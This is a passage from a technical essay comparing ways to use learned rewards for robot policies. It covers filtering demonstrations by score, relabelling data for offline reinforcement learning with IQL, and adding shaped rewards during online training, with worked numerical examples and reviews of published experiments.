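A stricter cut-off raises the average quality of the examples and reduces their number. A standard result on selection gives a rough idea of the exchange. Suppose that scores and true quality both follow bell curves and have correlation ρ. Keeping the top fraction f then raises average true quality by

gain = ρ × i(f)

standard deviations, where i(f) is the average standardised score of the kept attempts. For a mediocre score with ρ = 0.5:

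| Share kept | Attempts left of 1,000 | i(f) | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 100 | 1.75 | 0.88 |
| 1% | 10 | 2.67 | 1.33 |

Keeping the top tenth of attempts instead of the top half more than doubles the gain. Keeping only the top hundredth raises it by just a further 50% and leaves ten attempts to learn from. The last row is probably optimistic, because the formula assumes that the score is equally reliable everywhere, while attempts with inflated scores collect at the very top. The cut-off also limits how far the filter can move the policy in either direction, since keeping a tenth makes any recorded kind of attempt at most ten times as common.

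Too small a sample probably explains why filtering failed on the simulated pen, where only two or three demonstrations survived the cut.

Filtering by score can leave out some targets entirely, even when plenty of data remains. If attempts at hard targets score lower than attempts at easy ones, the best 100 attempts may all be at easy targets, leaving the policy with no examples of the hard ones. When the target of each attempt is known, a simple remedy is to rank the attempts separately for each target and keep the best tenth of each group.

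### Learning to Discern

*Learning to Discern* (Kuhar, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) used the procedure to train policies. The method starts from human demonstrations graded good, okay or bad. Any segment of a good demonstration counts as preferred to any segment of a bad one, so a small number of grades yields many comparisons.

An encoder turns each segment of states into a short vector, 12 numbers in the main configuration. Each state also carries its position in the recording, t/T, because the same arm position can be right early in a task and a sign of trouble late in it. The encoder learns from triplets of segments: an anchor a, a positive example p that should lie near it, and a negative example n that should lie further off. The usual form of this triplet loss is

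loss = max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m),

where d is the distance between two vectors and m is a margin. In one kind of triplet, the anchor and the positive come from different demonstrations with the same grade and the negative from another grade. In the other kind, the anchor and the positive are the final segments of any two demonstrations, whatever their grades, and the negative comes from elsewhere in the task. Every complete demonstration ends with the object in place, so the ending tells the encoder nothing about quality, and these triplets discourage it from inventing a difference.

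A second network, the quality critic, learns from the pairwise comparisons to map each vector to a single score. Kuhar and colleagues then fit a mixture of bell curves to the critic's scores, with different curves for different grades. They assign each segment sampled from a new demonstration to the grade that makes its score most probable, and rank the demonstration by its share of "good" segments.

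The main tests use the Square task from Robomimic, a collection of robot demonstrations by people of varying skill. In this task, a simulated arm has to fit a square nut over a peg. Six operators gave 50 demonstrations each, and the 300 demonstrations fall into three grades of 100. Half of them are used to train the filter, which then picks 50 from the other half. In the first test, the same six people appear in both halves, and the policy trains on the 50 picks plus 50 good demonstrations from the half used to train the filter. In the second, the halves come from different people, and the policy trains on the picks alone.

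| Selection | Good / okay / bad | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Same operators, 100 demonstrations** | | |
| Random picks | 68 / 16 / 16 | 0.44 |
| Learning to Discern | 93 / 4 / 3 | 0.66 |
| Perfect picks | 100 / 0 / 0 | 0.66 |
| **New operators, 50 demonstrations** | | |
| Random picks | 18 / 16 / 16 | 0.20 |
| Triplet encoder only | 23 / 20 / 7 | 0.36 |
| Pairwise comparisons only | 27 / 20 / 3 | 0.38 |
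| ELICIT | 23 / 20 / 7 | 0.38 |
| Learning to Discern | 39 / 8 / 3 | 0.44 |
| Perfect picks | 50 / 0 / 0 | 0.46 |

ELICIT is an earlier method that keeps demonstrations whose actions match the predictions of an expert policy. In the first test, Kuhar and colleagues also ran ILEED, which estimates each operator's skill without grades. ILEED reached 0.54.

These gains are large, and the filter more than doubled the success rate with new operators. The test with new operators is more informative because Robomimic assigns grades to operators (two good, two okay, two bad), so a filter can succeed with familiar operators by recognising who they are. It can't do that with new operators, but the test includes only one new person for each grade, which is weak evidence for claims about unfamiliar styles in general.

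A filter that reliably removes the worst demonstrations may capture most of the available gain. Performance rose from 0.20 to 0.36 or 0.38 when the selection had 7 bad demonstrations instead of 16. Among selections with three bad demonstrations, replacing most of the okay ones with good ones raised the number of good ones from 27 to 39 but added only 0.06. Two selections with identical composition differ by 0.02, so the smaller steps may be noise.

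The table doesn't include a policy trained on all 150 demonstrations. The random and filtered sets are the same size, so comparing them shows that the score is informative, but not whether discarding 100 demonstrations beats keeping them all. Sample size clearly matters on this task, since 100 good demonstrations gave 0.66 and 50 gave 0.46, although the two sets came from partly different people. But 100 demonstrations of which 68 were good gave 0.44, no better than 50 good ones. Evidently, extra good demonstrations helped, but the weaker third of the mixed set cancelled the benefit.

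Kuhar and colleagues also collected their own demonstrations, with camera images in the real-robot tasks:

| Task | Share of picks that were good, random → filtered | Success rate, random → filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Square, simulated | 37% → 95% | 10% → 32% |
| Stacking, real robot | 33% → 97% | 50% → 80% |
| Lifting, real robot | 33% → 45% | 30% → 53% |

The stacking result comes from ten trials per policy, and a difference of three successes could easily be due to chance. In the lifting task, the filter barely worked, yet success still rose by 23 points, so either the few replaced demonstrations were very harmful or the measurement is noisy. All three results point in the same direction, which is stronger evidence than any one of them alone.

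The best evidence for the filter's design is the number of good picks among new operators, which was 27 of 50 with pairwise comparisons alone and 39 with the full method. An ablation (a test that adds or removes one component at a time) measured the distance between the critic's scores for the three grades. The total distance was 0.42 with comparisons alone, 0.96 with the first kind of triplet, 1.77 with the position in time and 1.87 with the second kind of triplet. The position in time appears to matter a good deal. But these distances depend on the scale of the critic's output, so they are weaker evidence than the counts.

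### Robometer's retrieval from play data

The demonstrations in Learning to Discern all attempt the same task, but many robot datasets are messier. Liang and colleagues tested Robometer on one with 50 long, unannotated recordings of a two-armed robot that uncaps a pen, opens a bottle, opens a drawer, stirs a pot and unzips a pencil case, in random order. Robometer's training data did not include this robot. With this dataset, the filter has to find the clips of a given task as well as judge how well the robot did it.

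A program cuts the recordings wherever the speed of the hands or the state of the grippers changes, which gives 615 sub-trajectories, or clips. For each instruction, the filter keeps 100. Liang and colleagues ranked the clips in two ways. The preference version compares every clip with every other, records the results in a win matrix (a table of which clip beats which), and ranks the clips by their wins. A single pass through all pairs takes 188,805 comparisons per instruction. The progress version scores each clip only once and ranks the clips by the correlation between estimated progress and time.

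The baselines were RoboReward, ranked by the same correlation; SigLIP, a general model that measures how well an image matches a text; and STRAP, a method for retrieving sub-trajectories. Each selection of 100 clips was used to fine-tune π0.5, a robot policy pretrained on a large body of other data. On the two tasks in this final test, stirring the pot and opening the drawer, policies fine-tuned on Robometer's selections succeeded on average 4.5 times as often as those fine-tuned on the best baseline's.

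That ratio is imprecise because each result comes from 20 trials, only complete successes count, and the baselines did badly. If a baseline succeeded twice and Robometer nine times, the ratio would be 4.5, and one more baseline success would cut it to 3. Robometer's advantage still seems credible because the policies failed in different ways. The SigLIP policies often reached for the drawer without opening it, and the RoboReward policies often moved erratically.

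Liang and colleagues say the baselines did poorly because many of the clips were relevant to the task but showed failed or clumsy attempts. A smaller test with known labels gives this some support. Each of two tasks had three successes, two mediocre attempts and two failures, mixed with recordings of other tasks, and each method retrieved five recordings per task. For the drawer, both versions of Robometer found all three successes and no failures. For the pencil case, the progress version did the same, but the preference version retrieved two successes and one failure, as did STRAP. Picking five of the seven relevant recordings at random would find 2.1 successes on average, so finding all three is a gain of about one recording per task.

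If the 615 clips are spread evenly across tasks, about 123 belong to each. A perfect selection of 100 would then leave out all 492 irrelevant clips but only the worst 23 relevant ones, so the main result tests relevance more strictly than quality. As with Learning to Discern, the experiment compares one selection with another. It doesn't include a policy trained on all the clips of one task, which would show how much judging quality adds.

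### SARA's outlier rule

Rajaram and colleagues instead propose a filter that drops any trajectory far from both of SARA's set vectors, z* for the preferred clips and n* for the non-preferred ones. The idea came from a plot of the labelled Hopper medium-replay clips, where some low-reward clips lay apart from both groups.

The plot is weak support for a filter. It covers one dataset and shows clips used to train the encoder, whereas a filter has to sort unlabelled recordings. The rule also relies on long distances, which are unreliable in a t-SNE plot because the method flattens many dimensions into two by keeping near neighbours together. Rajaram and colleagues did not train a policy on filtered data.

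The rule also has a gap if one applies it as written. Take three clips with these cosine similarities:

| Clip | Similarity to z* | Similarity to n* | Outlier rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | −0.8 | Keep |
| B | −0.8 | 0.9 | Keep |
| C | 0.1 | 0.0 | Drop |

Clip B looks just like the clips the labellers rejected, but the rule keeps it because it is close to one of the two vectors. A policy would then learn from both A and B. The filter needs a second condition, such as requiring a clip to be closer to z* than to n*. A simpler option is to require a similarity to z* of at least, say, 0.5, which drops both B and C. But that is ordinary filtering by SARA's reward, so the outlier rule adds nothing. The rule may be more useful for checking labels, by flagging clips that a labeller preferred but the encoder places far from the other preferred clips.

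### Luck

A trajectory can score well by luck, so filtering by score can make the cloned policy worse even when every score is correct. Suppose a dataset holds 100 trips, 50 by a safe route that always earns 6 and 50 by a risky route that earns 10 with probability 0.3 and nothing otherwise, for an average of 3. About 15 risky trips will succeed, and a filter that keeps the top 15% will keep only those. The clone will then take the risky route every time and earn 3 on average, whereas cloning all 100 trips would have earned 4.5.

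In *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022), Keiran Paster and colleagues raised this problem for policies that learn to reproduce high-return trajectories. They proposed judging each trajectory by the average return of similar ones. That works in the example because the risky route has a lower average return, but it again requires estimating expected return, which is much of what filtering was supposed to avoid. A looser cut-off takes less work. Keeping every trip that earned at least 6 leaves 50 safe trips and 15 risky ones, and the clone then earns about 5.3.

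In Hopper and Walker2d, chance enters only through small variations in the starting position, so luck has little effect and results there can't show how filtering handles it. A preference score also doesn't have to follow the outcome. A labeller who watches a risky trip succeed can still prefer the safe one, and a reward model can learn that preference. Robometer's score lacks this protection, since a video of a lucky success shows a completed task. I expect lucky trajectories to be a serious problem where chance decides much of the outcome and the score depends only on the outcome.

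### Lost recoveries

A cloned policy makes small errors, and each error takes it to a state slightly unlike the recorded ones, where it is more likely to make another. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that the total error can grow with the square of the task's length. The policy learns how to get back on course by imitating recordings in which someone slips and recovers. Those recordings tend to score worse than flawless ones, so a strict filter removes them first.

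Some scores penalize recoveries especially heavily. The progress version of Robometer's filter ranks clips by how closely progress correlates with time. If the robot drops a lid and picks it up again, progress rises, falls and rises again, so the correlation is lower than in a clip where progress climbs steadily to the halfway point and the robot stops. The filter would therefore rank the unfinished attempt above the one with the recovery. The critic in Learning to Discern also gives low scores to jittery or waving segments, some of which may be corrections.

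There is only indirect evidence of how much filtering hurts the policy by removing examples of recovery from mistakes. On Square, training on 50 good demonstrations gave a success rate of 0.46, while a random mixture of the same size gave 0.20, so any recoveries in the weaker demonstrations helped less than those demonstrations' flaws hurt. Good operators also make mistakes, and their recordings may contain all the recoveries the policy needs. Losing the weaker demonstrations' recoveries could matter more on a longer task, or if the selected recordings were nearly perfect.

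The natural response is to filter segments instead of whole recordings. Kuhar and colleagues list the loss of good sections in poor demonstrations as a limitation of their own method, even though their critic already scores segments. If a segment is scored by the progress made between its start and end, one that begins with the lid on the floor and ends with it on the pot scores very well. Filtering by this score keeps the recovery and drops the slip that made it necessary.

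### Filtering a language model's own output

Developers of language models use the same procedure on text. The model answers each prompt several times, a reward model scores the answers, and supervised fine-tuning trains the model on the best. In 2023, Caglar Gulcehre and colleagues tested their version, Reinforced Self-Training (ReST), on machine translation. ReST generates a dataset, trains on it in several rounds with a rising score cut-off, and can then generate a new dataset from the improved model. Generating new data repeatedly lets the model move further from the original policy than filtering a fixed dataset once could. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same loop for reasoning, with filters that judge either whole answers or single steps. Judging steps helps because a model can reach the right answer by luck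 despite faulty reasoning, and a filter that checks only the answer will keep that reasoning for training.

The technique also works for agents, which are language models that act over many turns by running commands or editing files. In *SWE-smith* (2025), John Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model on about 5,000 software repair attempts that passed the software's tests. The tests took the place of a learned reward. Liu and colleagues point out that such checkers need problems with a verifiable answer and often check only the end result. Learned reward models can score other tasks, but many become unreliable when the subject, difficulty or format differs from their training data. Robometer's play-data experiment (2026) is also relevant because π0.5 is built on a vision-language model, but it used a learned reward model, which selected robot clips that were new to it.

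## The case for keeping all the data and relabelling it

An attempt that ends with a dropped cup may begin with the best grasp in the dataset. Filtering out the attempt would discard that grasp. Relabelling the attempt with learned rewards keeps all of it, so offline reinforcement learning can combine the grasp with a successful ending from another attempt.

### Joining two half-good attempts

Suppose a dataset holds two attempts. Both start at S, pass through M and finish at G, and an accurate reward model scores them like this:

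| Attempt | S to M | M to G | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

The clone earns 6 if the filter keeps only attempt 2, but 5.5 on average if the filter keeps both attempts, because the clone then chooses at random at S and again at M. The best route follows attempt 1 to M and attempt 2 from there. It earns 9, but no selection of whole attempts makes a clone take it reliably.

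An algorithm that learns values works backwards from the end. At M, the two recorded actions are worth 1 and 5, so M is worth 5 to a policy that chooses well. So at S, attempt 1's action is worth 4 + 5 = 9 and attempt 2's is worth 1 + 5 = 6. The policy follows attempt 1 to M and attempt 2 from there. This is called stitching, and it works only where recordings pass through the same state. A real robot never returns to exactly the same state, so the value network has to treat nearby states as alike, which is sometimes a mistake.

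Filtering segments would also find the best route here, because each good half scores well by itself. It fails when a segment leads to reward only later. If one segment earns 0 but leads to a state where the arm can earn 5, and another earns 2 but leads to no further reward, the filter keeps the second. A value-based algorithm correctly chooses the first, because it counts later reward and so values the two segments at 5 and 2.

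The advantage of stitching grows quickly with the length of the task. Suppose a task has 20 junctions, the routes rejoin after each one, and the recorded attempts choose correctly half the time at each. About one attempt in a million gets all 20 right, so a filter has almost no chance of finding one among 1,000. But about 500 of those 1,000 attempts choose correctly at any given junction, and stitching can combine those choices.

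### How IQL uses the new labels

After relabelling, each recorded step consists of a state s, an action a, a learned reward r̂ and the next state s′. The offline algorithm uses r̂ in place of the true reward.

Ordinary Q-learning estimates Q(s, a), the return that follows action a in state s, by fitting it to r̂ + γ max Q(s′, a′). The maximum runs over all possible actions a′, including those that nobody recorded, so it tends to pick an action whose value the network overestimates. Ilya Kostrikov, Ashvin Nair and Sergey Levine designed IQL in 2021 to avoid this. It learns a second function, V(s), from recorded actions only, and alternates between these updates:

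1. Fit V(s) to the values Q(s, a) of the recorded actions with a lopsided squared error. The error counts with weight η when Q is above V and 1 − η when Q is below V, where η is between 0.5 and 1.
2. Fit Q(s, a) to r̂ + γV(s′).
3. Train the policy to copy recorded actions, each with weight exp(β[Q(s, a) − V(s)]), where β sets how strongly the policy favours the better ones.

At M in the example, the recorded actions are worth 1 and 5. With η = 0.5, V is their average, 3. With η = 0.9, V is 4.6, the solution of 0.9(5 − V) = 0.1(V − 1), which is close to the value of the better recorded action. With β = 1, the policy then gives that action about 55 times the weight of the other.

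IQL also handles luck better than a filter does. Its second update averages over the outcomes that followed an action, so it would choose the safe route in the earlier example of risky trips. But this works only if the reward model scores the steps correctly.

### Which comparisons to ask for

Shin and colleagues built their version of the pipeline, offline preference-based reward learning (OPRL), for an owner who can answer only a few questions. They train several reward networks on the same labels from different random starting points, then search random pairs of segments for one on which the networks differ. They tried two ways to measure this:

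disagreement = p(1 − p),

information gain = H(mean prediction) − mean of H(each prediction).

Here p is the share of networks that predict the first segment will be preferred, and H is the entropy of a yes-or-no prediction, which is largest at a probability of 0.5. Suppose half the networks give the first segment a 52% chance of being preferred and the other half give it 48%. Disagreement is at its maximum of 0.25, but the information gain is almost zero because every network's prediction is close to 50%. If the predictions are 95% and 5% instead, disagreement is still 0.25, but the information gain rises to about 0.5 nats because the owner's answer would show which half of the networks is wrong.

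To compare the two, Shin and colleagues chose five datasets on which constant rewards had done badly. A program answered the preference queries using the true reward. In the table, a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100. Each score is the average of three runs.

| Dataset | Random pairs | Disagreement | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 |
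| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 |
| HalfCheetah random | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 |
| Kitchen complete | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 |

The mazes took 10 and 15 comparisons, and HalfCheetah took 200. Shin and colleagues conclude that disagreement beat random pairs on all five tasks, but in their results random pairs did much better on merging traffic. Information gain has the highest average only because of the kitchen, where the raw score with the true reward was about 0.3, so a small change in score changes the percentage a lot. Without the kitchen, information gain does no better than random pairs. Disagreement is therefore a reasonable default, though the evidence for it is limited.

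The more impressive results concern behaviour that is rare in the data. Shin and colleagues recorded 1,000 random runs of a cart with a hinged pole. On average, the pole was upright and the cart in view for 23 of 200 steps. A policy trained on preferences for balancing raised this to 111 steps. Another, trained on preferences for spinning the pole counter-clockwise, did so for 190 steps, compared with 72 in the recordings. Both comparisons are with the average recording, so they don't show how well a policy that imitated only the best recordings would have done.

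Shin and colleagues ran a pilot study with six people. On the medium maze, the best version scored 122.6, compared with 134.6 for the true reward. All six participants taught the agent to circle an open maze.

### Credit for single steps

Filtering whole trajectories requires only their total rewards, but relabelling requires a sensible reward at every step, because stitching together parts of different trajectories separates steps that the labeller judged together.

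*In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how a learned reward can mislead an algorithm that stitches parts of different recordings together. Two recorded routes leave the same starting point, one through X that earns 4 and one through Y that earns 2. A recording that began elsewhere shows a better way out of Y, which would raise the second route's total to 3. The learned reward is too high by 1 for this exit and by 0.5 for the step to Y, so the stitched route appears to earn 4.5 and the algorithm takes it. A policy that kept to complete recorded routes would have gone through X. The learned reward ranks all four labelled comparisons in the example correctly, so checking it against those labels would not reveal the error.

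Credit is harder to assign when outcomes depend on chance. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) uses a choice between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble that wins 10% of the time and otherwise loses. The labelled pairs overrepresented wins. When a winning gamble is preferred to the safe option, an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can assign reward to the decision to gamble as well as to the win. In almost half of 500 runs, the model gave the decision to gamble a higher reward than the safe option, even though every run predicted all the labels correctly.

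Their method, Hindsight Preference Learning, makes the reward of a step depend on what followed it. It has three stages:

1. Train a variational autoencoder on the unlabelled data. This network compresses the next k steps into a short vector z and learns which values of z are likely after a given state and action.
2. Fit a reward r(s, a, z) to the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss.
3. Relabel each step with the average of r(s, a, z) over many likely futures z.

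If gambling gets a reward of +1 when it wins and −1 when it loses, its average reward is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so the safe choice is better. The labelled pairs don't have to reflect the true odds, because the odds come from the unlabelled data. One possible problem is double counting, because the reward of a step already includes some of what happens later, and IQL then adds the later rewards again.

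Gao and colleagues compared their method with other learned rewards, all using IQL, and with a clone of the preferred segments:

| Dataset | True reward | Clone of preferred segments | Bradley–Terry | Preference Transformer | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium-replay | 97.4 | 22.2 | 64.3 | 77.4 | 83.0 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 107.4 | 5.2 | 86.3 | 78.7 | 104.0 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 82.2 | 9.0 | 69.5 | 64.0 | 64.1 |
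| Walker2d medium-expert | 111.7 | 0.4 | 90.8 | 102.2 | 108.9 |
| Pen, human | 78.5 | 36.4 | 14.1 | 11.2 | 70.9 |
| Pen, cloned | 83.4 | 31.1 | 13.8 | 11.9 | 33.1 |

The clone's terrible results on Hopper and Walker2d are not a fair test of filtering, because it was trained only on segments that had won a labelled comparison. On Hopper medium-expert, that is at most 10,000 of two million steps. A filter would have scored the whole dataset, and its best tenth would contain about 200,000 steps. On the pen task, even with so little data, the clone scored more than twice as high as IQL with an ordinary learned reward. The hindsight reward did far better than the clone on the human data but about the same on the cloned data, where its standard deviation was almost 20.

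The Bradley–Terry column also weakens the earlier case for the Preference Transformer, which rested mostly on the ordinary model's score of 11.6 on Hopper medium-replay. Gao and colleagues got 64.3 with their own implementation of the ordinary model, and they note that choices such as how to normalise the reward can matter a lot. Much of the original difference may have come from these implementation choices.

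### What the data and labels must provide

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, worked out how much data this kind of learning needs. Their coverage condition compares the best policy π* with the policy μ that collected the data:

C = max d_h^π*(s, a) / d_h^μ(s, a).

Here d_h^π*(s, a) is the probability that the best policy is in state s and takes action a at step h, and d_h^μ(s, a) is the same probability for the data. The maximum runs over all steps, states and actions. In the two-attempt example, the best policy always takes attempt 1's route to M and attempt 2's route from M, and half the data takes each, so the ratio is 2. It is also 2 in the task with 20 junctions, where only one attempt in a million is right throughout. So the data must contain every part of the best behaviour often enough, but no single recording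 has to contain all of it. If the best policy takes an action that the data lacks, C is infinite and nothing is guaranteed.

For n labelled pairs of trajectories with H steps each, Ren and Xie prove that the return falls short of the best policy's by at most about

√(1 + 1/α) × [H²√(C/n) + √(cHC/n)],

leaving out logarithmic factors and errors from imperfect networks or unfinished training. The constants α and c depend on the comparison model. If they stay fixed and the first term dominates, halving the shortfall takes four times as many pairs, and doubling the length of the task takes 16 times as many. When each trajectory instead has a numerical score for its total return, the same H² term appears, and Ren and Xie prove that no algorithm can improve on it. Learning from one score per trajectory needs about H⁴/ε² trajectories to come within ε of the best return, while the known lower bound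 with a reward at every step is H³/ε².

This is encouraging for relabelling, but the theorem covers a more cautious method than the usual pipeline. It assumes that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the network can represent the true reward. Its algorithm also fits the reward and value function together, favouring candidates that fit the data well but assign the current policy a low value. The usual pipeline instead fixes one reward and treats it as correct. Since n counts only labelled pairs, a large unlabelled dataset does not tighten the bound. The constants may also be large, because when two returns are far apart, the winner is almost certain and the label provides little information about the size of the difference. I expect this to become more common as trajectories get longer.

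Ren and Xie also show that if an attempt is labelled 1 when every stage succeeds and 0 otherwise, any offline method may need on the order of 2^H trajectories for a task with H stages, even when C is no larger than 2. With 20 stages, that is about a million. The label is 0 whether the robot got one stage wrong or all 20, so the algorithm can't find the good parts to join. An owner with a long task should therefore ask labellers to judge partial progress as well as whether the attempt succeeded.

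### Training a policy without a reward

One way to avoid the difficulty of assigning credit to single steps is to skip the reward, as Kang and colleagues do in offline preference-guided policy optimisation (OPPO). An encoder turns each recorded trajectory into a vector z, and a policy π(a | s, z) learns to reproduce the trajectory from its vector. At the same time, training moves another vector, z*, closer to the preferred trajectories than to the rejected ones. The finished policy acts with z = z*. On four Hopper and Walker2d datasets with human labels, OPPO averaged 95.6, compared with 83.7 for IQL with the Preference Transformer's reward. Over nine datasets with computer-generated labels, OPPO scored an average of 15 points higher when conditioned on z* than on the vector of the best recorded trajectory, which suggests that it does more than imitate the best recording.

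Direct preference-based policy optimisation (DPPO) trains a network to predict preferences, uses it to label pairs from the whole dataset, and trains the policy to act more like the predicted winners.

Both methods produce a policy, so they don't give the owner a reward to add to a task reward for shaping. They also don't provide a ready-made score for filtering, although distance from OPPO's z* could perhaps serve as one. A reward model is easier to reuse. For example, Rajaram and colleagues applied SARA's reward, derived from Hopper labels, to Walker2d recordings, though that dataset is an easy test.

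In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) first train a network on unlabelled data to predict which states and actions the agent will visit later under many different policies. They then use preferences to find the vector z that selects one of these policies, and fine-tune the network. The method never trains a separate reward model, but its simplest form assumes that the reward is the inner product of z and a vector for each state and action, so z still implies a reward.

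### Weighting trajectories by score

An owner can also clone all the data but give better attempts more weight. In the cloning loss, she replaces the weights of 1 and 0 with

wᵢ = exp(scoreᵢ / T),

where the temperature T sets how sharply the weights differ. A very small T keeps only the best attempt, and a very large T treats them all alike.

Weighting keeps examples of hard targets that a cut-off can remove entirely, and the clone still favours the better attempts at them. Weighting should therefore help most when the dataset is small or when some situations appear only in low-scoring attempts. The benefit comes from this coverage, since weighting doesn't by itself make better use of a limited number of examples. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and T = 1. The weights raise the average score by one standard deviation, and the weighted set is statistically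 equivalent to about 37% of the original number of attempts. A cut-off that gives the same improvement keeps 38% of them.

The closest evidence comes from Decision Transformer, which Lili Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021. It trains on every trajectory and tells the policy at each step how much return is still to come. At test time, the user specifies a high return. In experiments with true rewards, cloning the best fraction of the data was competitive with Decision Transformer on D4RL, where data are plentiful. Decision Transformer did much better than cloning on Atari games with only 1% of the usual data, which fits the argument about small datasets. This support is indirect because Decision Transformer doesn't weight the trajectories.

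Tu and colleagues combined Decision Transformer with a value function, both trained on learned rewards. Their method, DTR, begins mostly as imitation and gradually gives more influence to the estimated values, so that stitching starts from behaviour close to the recorded trajectories. The table gives average scores for each group of datasets:

| Datasets | IQL | Decision Transformer | DTR |
|---|---|---|---|
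| Three medium | 57.5 | 54.6 | 73.6 |
| Three medium-replay | 64.1 | 51.9 | 71.3 |
| Three medium-expert | 98.2 | 96.0 | 103.7 |
| Six simulated-hand datasets | 38.1 | 41.3 | 49.1 |

IQL's largest advantage over Decision Transformer is on medium-replay, the most varied of the locomotion data, where stitching should help most. This advantage is uncertain because Tu and colleagues took IQL's locomotion scores from another group's experiments. Kang and colleagues also got an average of 63.9 from Decision Transformer on the same three medium-replay datasets, using a reward learned from computer-generated labels. DTR's lead is more consistent, but part of the gain comes from averaging several reward models after normalising each one. DTR's average over the nine locomotion datasets fell from 82.9 to 80.3 without that normalisation, and to 79.6 when the weight on the values was fixed instead of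 gradually increased.

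## The case for adding the learned reward during online training

Offline, the arm's owner can teach only what her recordings contain. If none of them shows a counter-clockwise move to a hard target, a filter has nothing to select, and relabelling can help only if pieces of other recordings can be stitched into such a move. During online training, the arm may find these moves by trying them. The task reward also stays in place and trains the arm to reach the target, so the owner's examples have to teach the learned reward only the direction of movement.

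People add a reward term either to help the agent learn the same goal faster or to change the goal. These purposes need different kinds of term, because a term that can never change which policy is best is no use to someone who wants a different policy.

### Learning the same goal faster

An untrained robot arm rarely touches a small target, so it receives a reward of 0 at almost every step and learns little from most attempts. A bonus for getting closer gives it more to learn from, but a poorly designed bonus can reward the wrong behaviour. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described an agent that learned to ride a simulated bicycle in circles near the start, because it received a bonus for riding towards its destination and no penalty for riding away.

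Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to avoid this. Their method, potential-based shaping, starts from any function Φ(s) of the state, called a potential, and adds this to the reward at each step:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted bonuses sum to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the potential is set to 0 wherever an episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The same holds for an endless episode with a bounded potential, because γᵀ approaches 0. The agent can't influence −Φ(s₀), so every policy gains or loses the same amount and the best policy remains the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any single-step bonus without this form changes the best policy for some combination of environment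 and task reward.

An arm that moves between eight positions on a circle shows how such a bonus speeds up learning. The target is three steps away clockwise and five steps away counter-clockwise. Touching it gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and γ is 0.9. The clockwise route has a return of 0.9² = 0.81 and the counter-clockwise route 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656. The potential of each position is the best return available from there. A first step clockwise then gets a bonus of 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0, and a first step counter-clockwise gets 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.81 ≈ −0.154. This penalty equals the difference in return between the two routes, and the arm receives it at the first step instead of having to reach the target first.

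Nobody has this ideal potential before training, but a learned score can approximate it. Robometer's progress estimate p is a natural candidate, since a bonus of γp′ − p rewards progress and cancels that reward when the robot undoes its work. Liang and colleagues measured the possible gain in speed on two simulated household tasks, though they did not test the potential-based form. They chose tasks that reinforcement learning eventually solves almost every time with only a success signal, so that the methods would differ in speed rather than final success. Training on the dense learned reward was two to four times as sample-efficient as training on the success signal alone.

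A dense reward can also reduce how far ahead the agent has to plan. When Liang and colleagues trained IQL offline on recordings from a real robot arm, Robometer's rewards worked best with a discount factor of 0.9, the lowest of the three values they tried.

### Changing the goal

The owner who wants counter-clockwise movement needs a term that does change the best policy. Suppose each counter-clockwise step on the circle earns an extra λ, and suppose the arm can pass the target without touching it and go round again. The three options then have these returns:

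- clockwise to the target: 0.81
- counter-clockwise to the target: 0.656 + λ(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656) = 0.656 + 4.095λ
- circling for ever: λ/(1 − 0.9) = 10λ

Counter-clockwise beats clockwise when λ exceeds 0.154/4.095 ≈ 0.038. Circling beats both when λ exceeds 0.656/5.905 ≈ 0.111.

| λ | Clockwise | Counter-clockwise | Circling | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.20 | Clockwise |
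| 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.50 | Counter-clockwise |
| 0.10 | 0.81 | 1.07 | 1.00 | Counter-clockwise |
| 0.20 | 0.81 | 1.48 | 2.00 | Circling |

The owner gets what she wants only if λ falls between 0.038 and 0.111. Below that range the preference has no effect on the best policy, and above it the arm never touches the target. The range depends on the discount factor γ. The upper limit is (1 − γ)/γ, so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers it to about 0.010, and the lower limit drops to about 0.004. A weight of 0.05 therefore works when γ is 0.9 but is about five times the upper limit when γ is 0.99.

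Potential-based shaping can't produce the counter-clockwise route at any weight. Let the potential be λ times the number of counter-clockwise steps from the starting position to the current one. The five steps of the counter-clockwise route then earn bonuses of 0.9λ, 0.8λ, 0.7λ, 0.6λ and −4λ, and their discounted sum is zero. The bonuses for the clockwise route and for endless circling also sum to zero. However large λ is, the returns therefore stay at 0.81 for the clockwise route, 0.656 for the counter-clockwise route and 0 for circling. No potential can rise with every counter-clockwise step around a closed loop, just as a walker who returns to the starting point can't have gone uphill the whole way.

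### Why a positive score rewards long episodes

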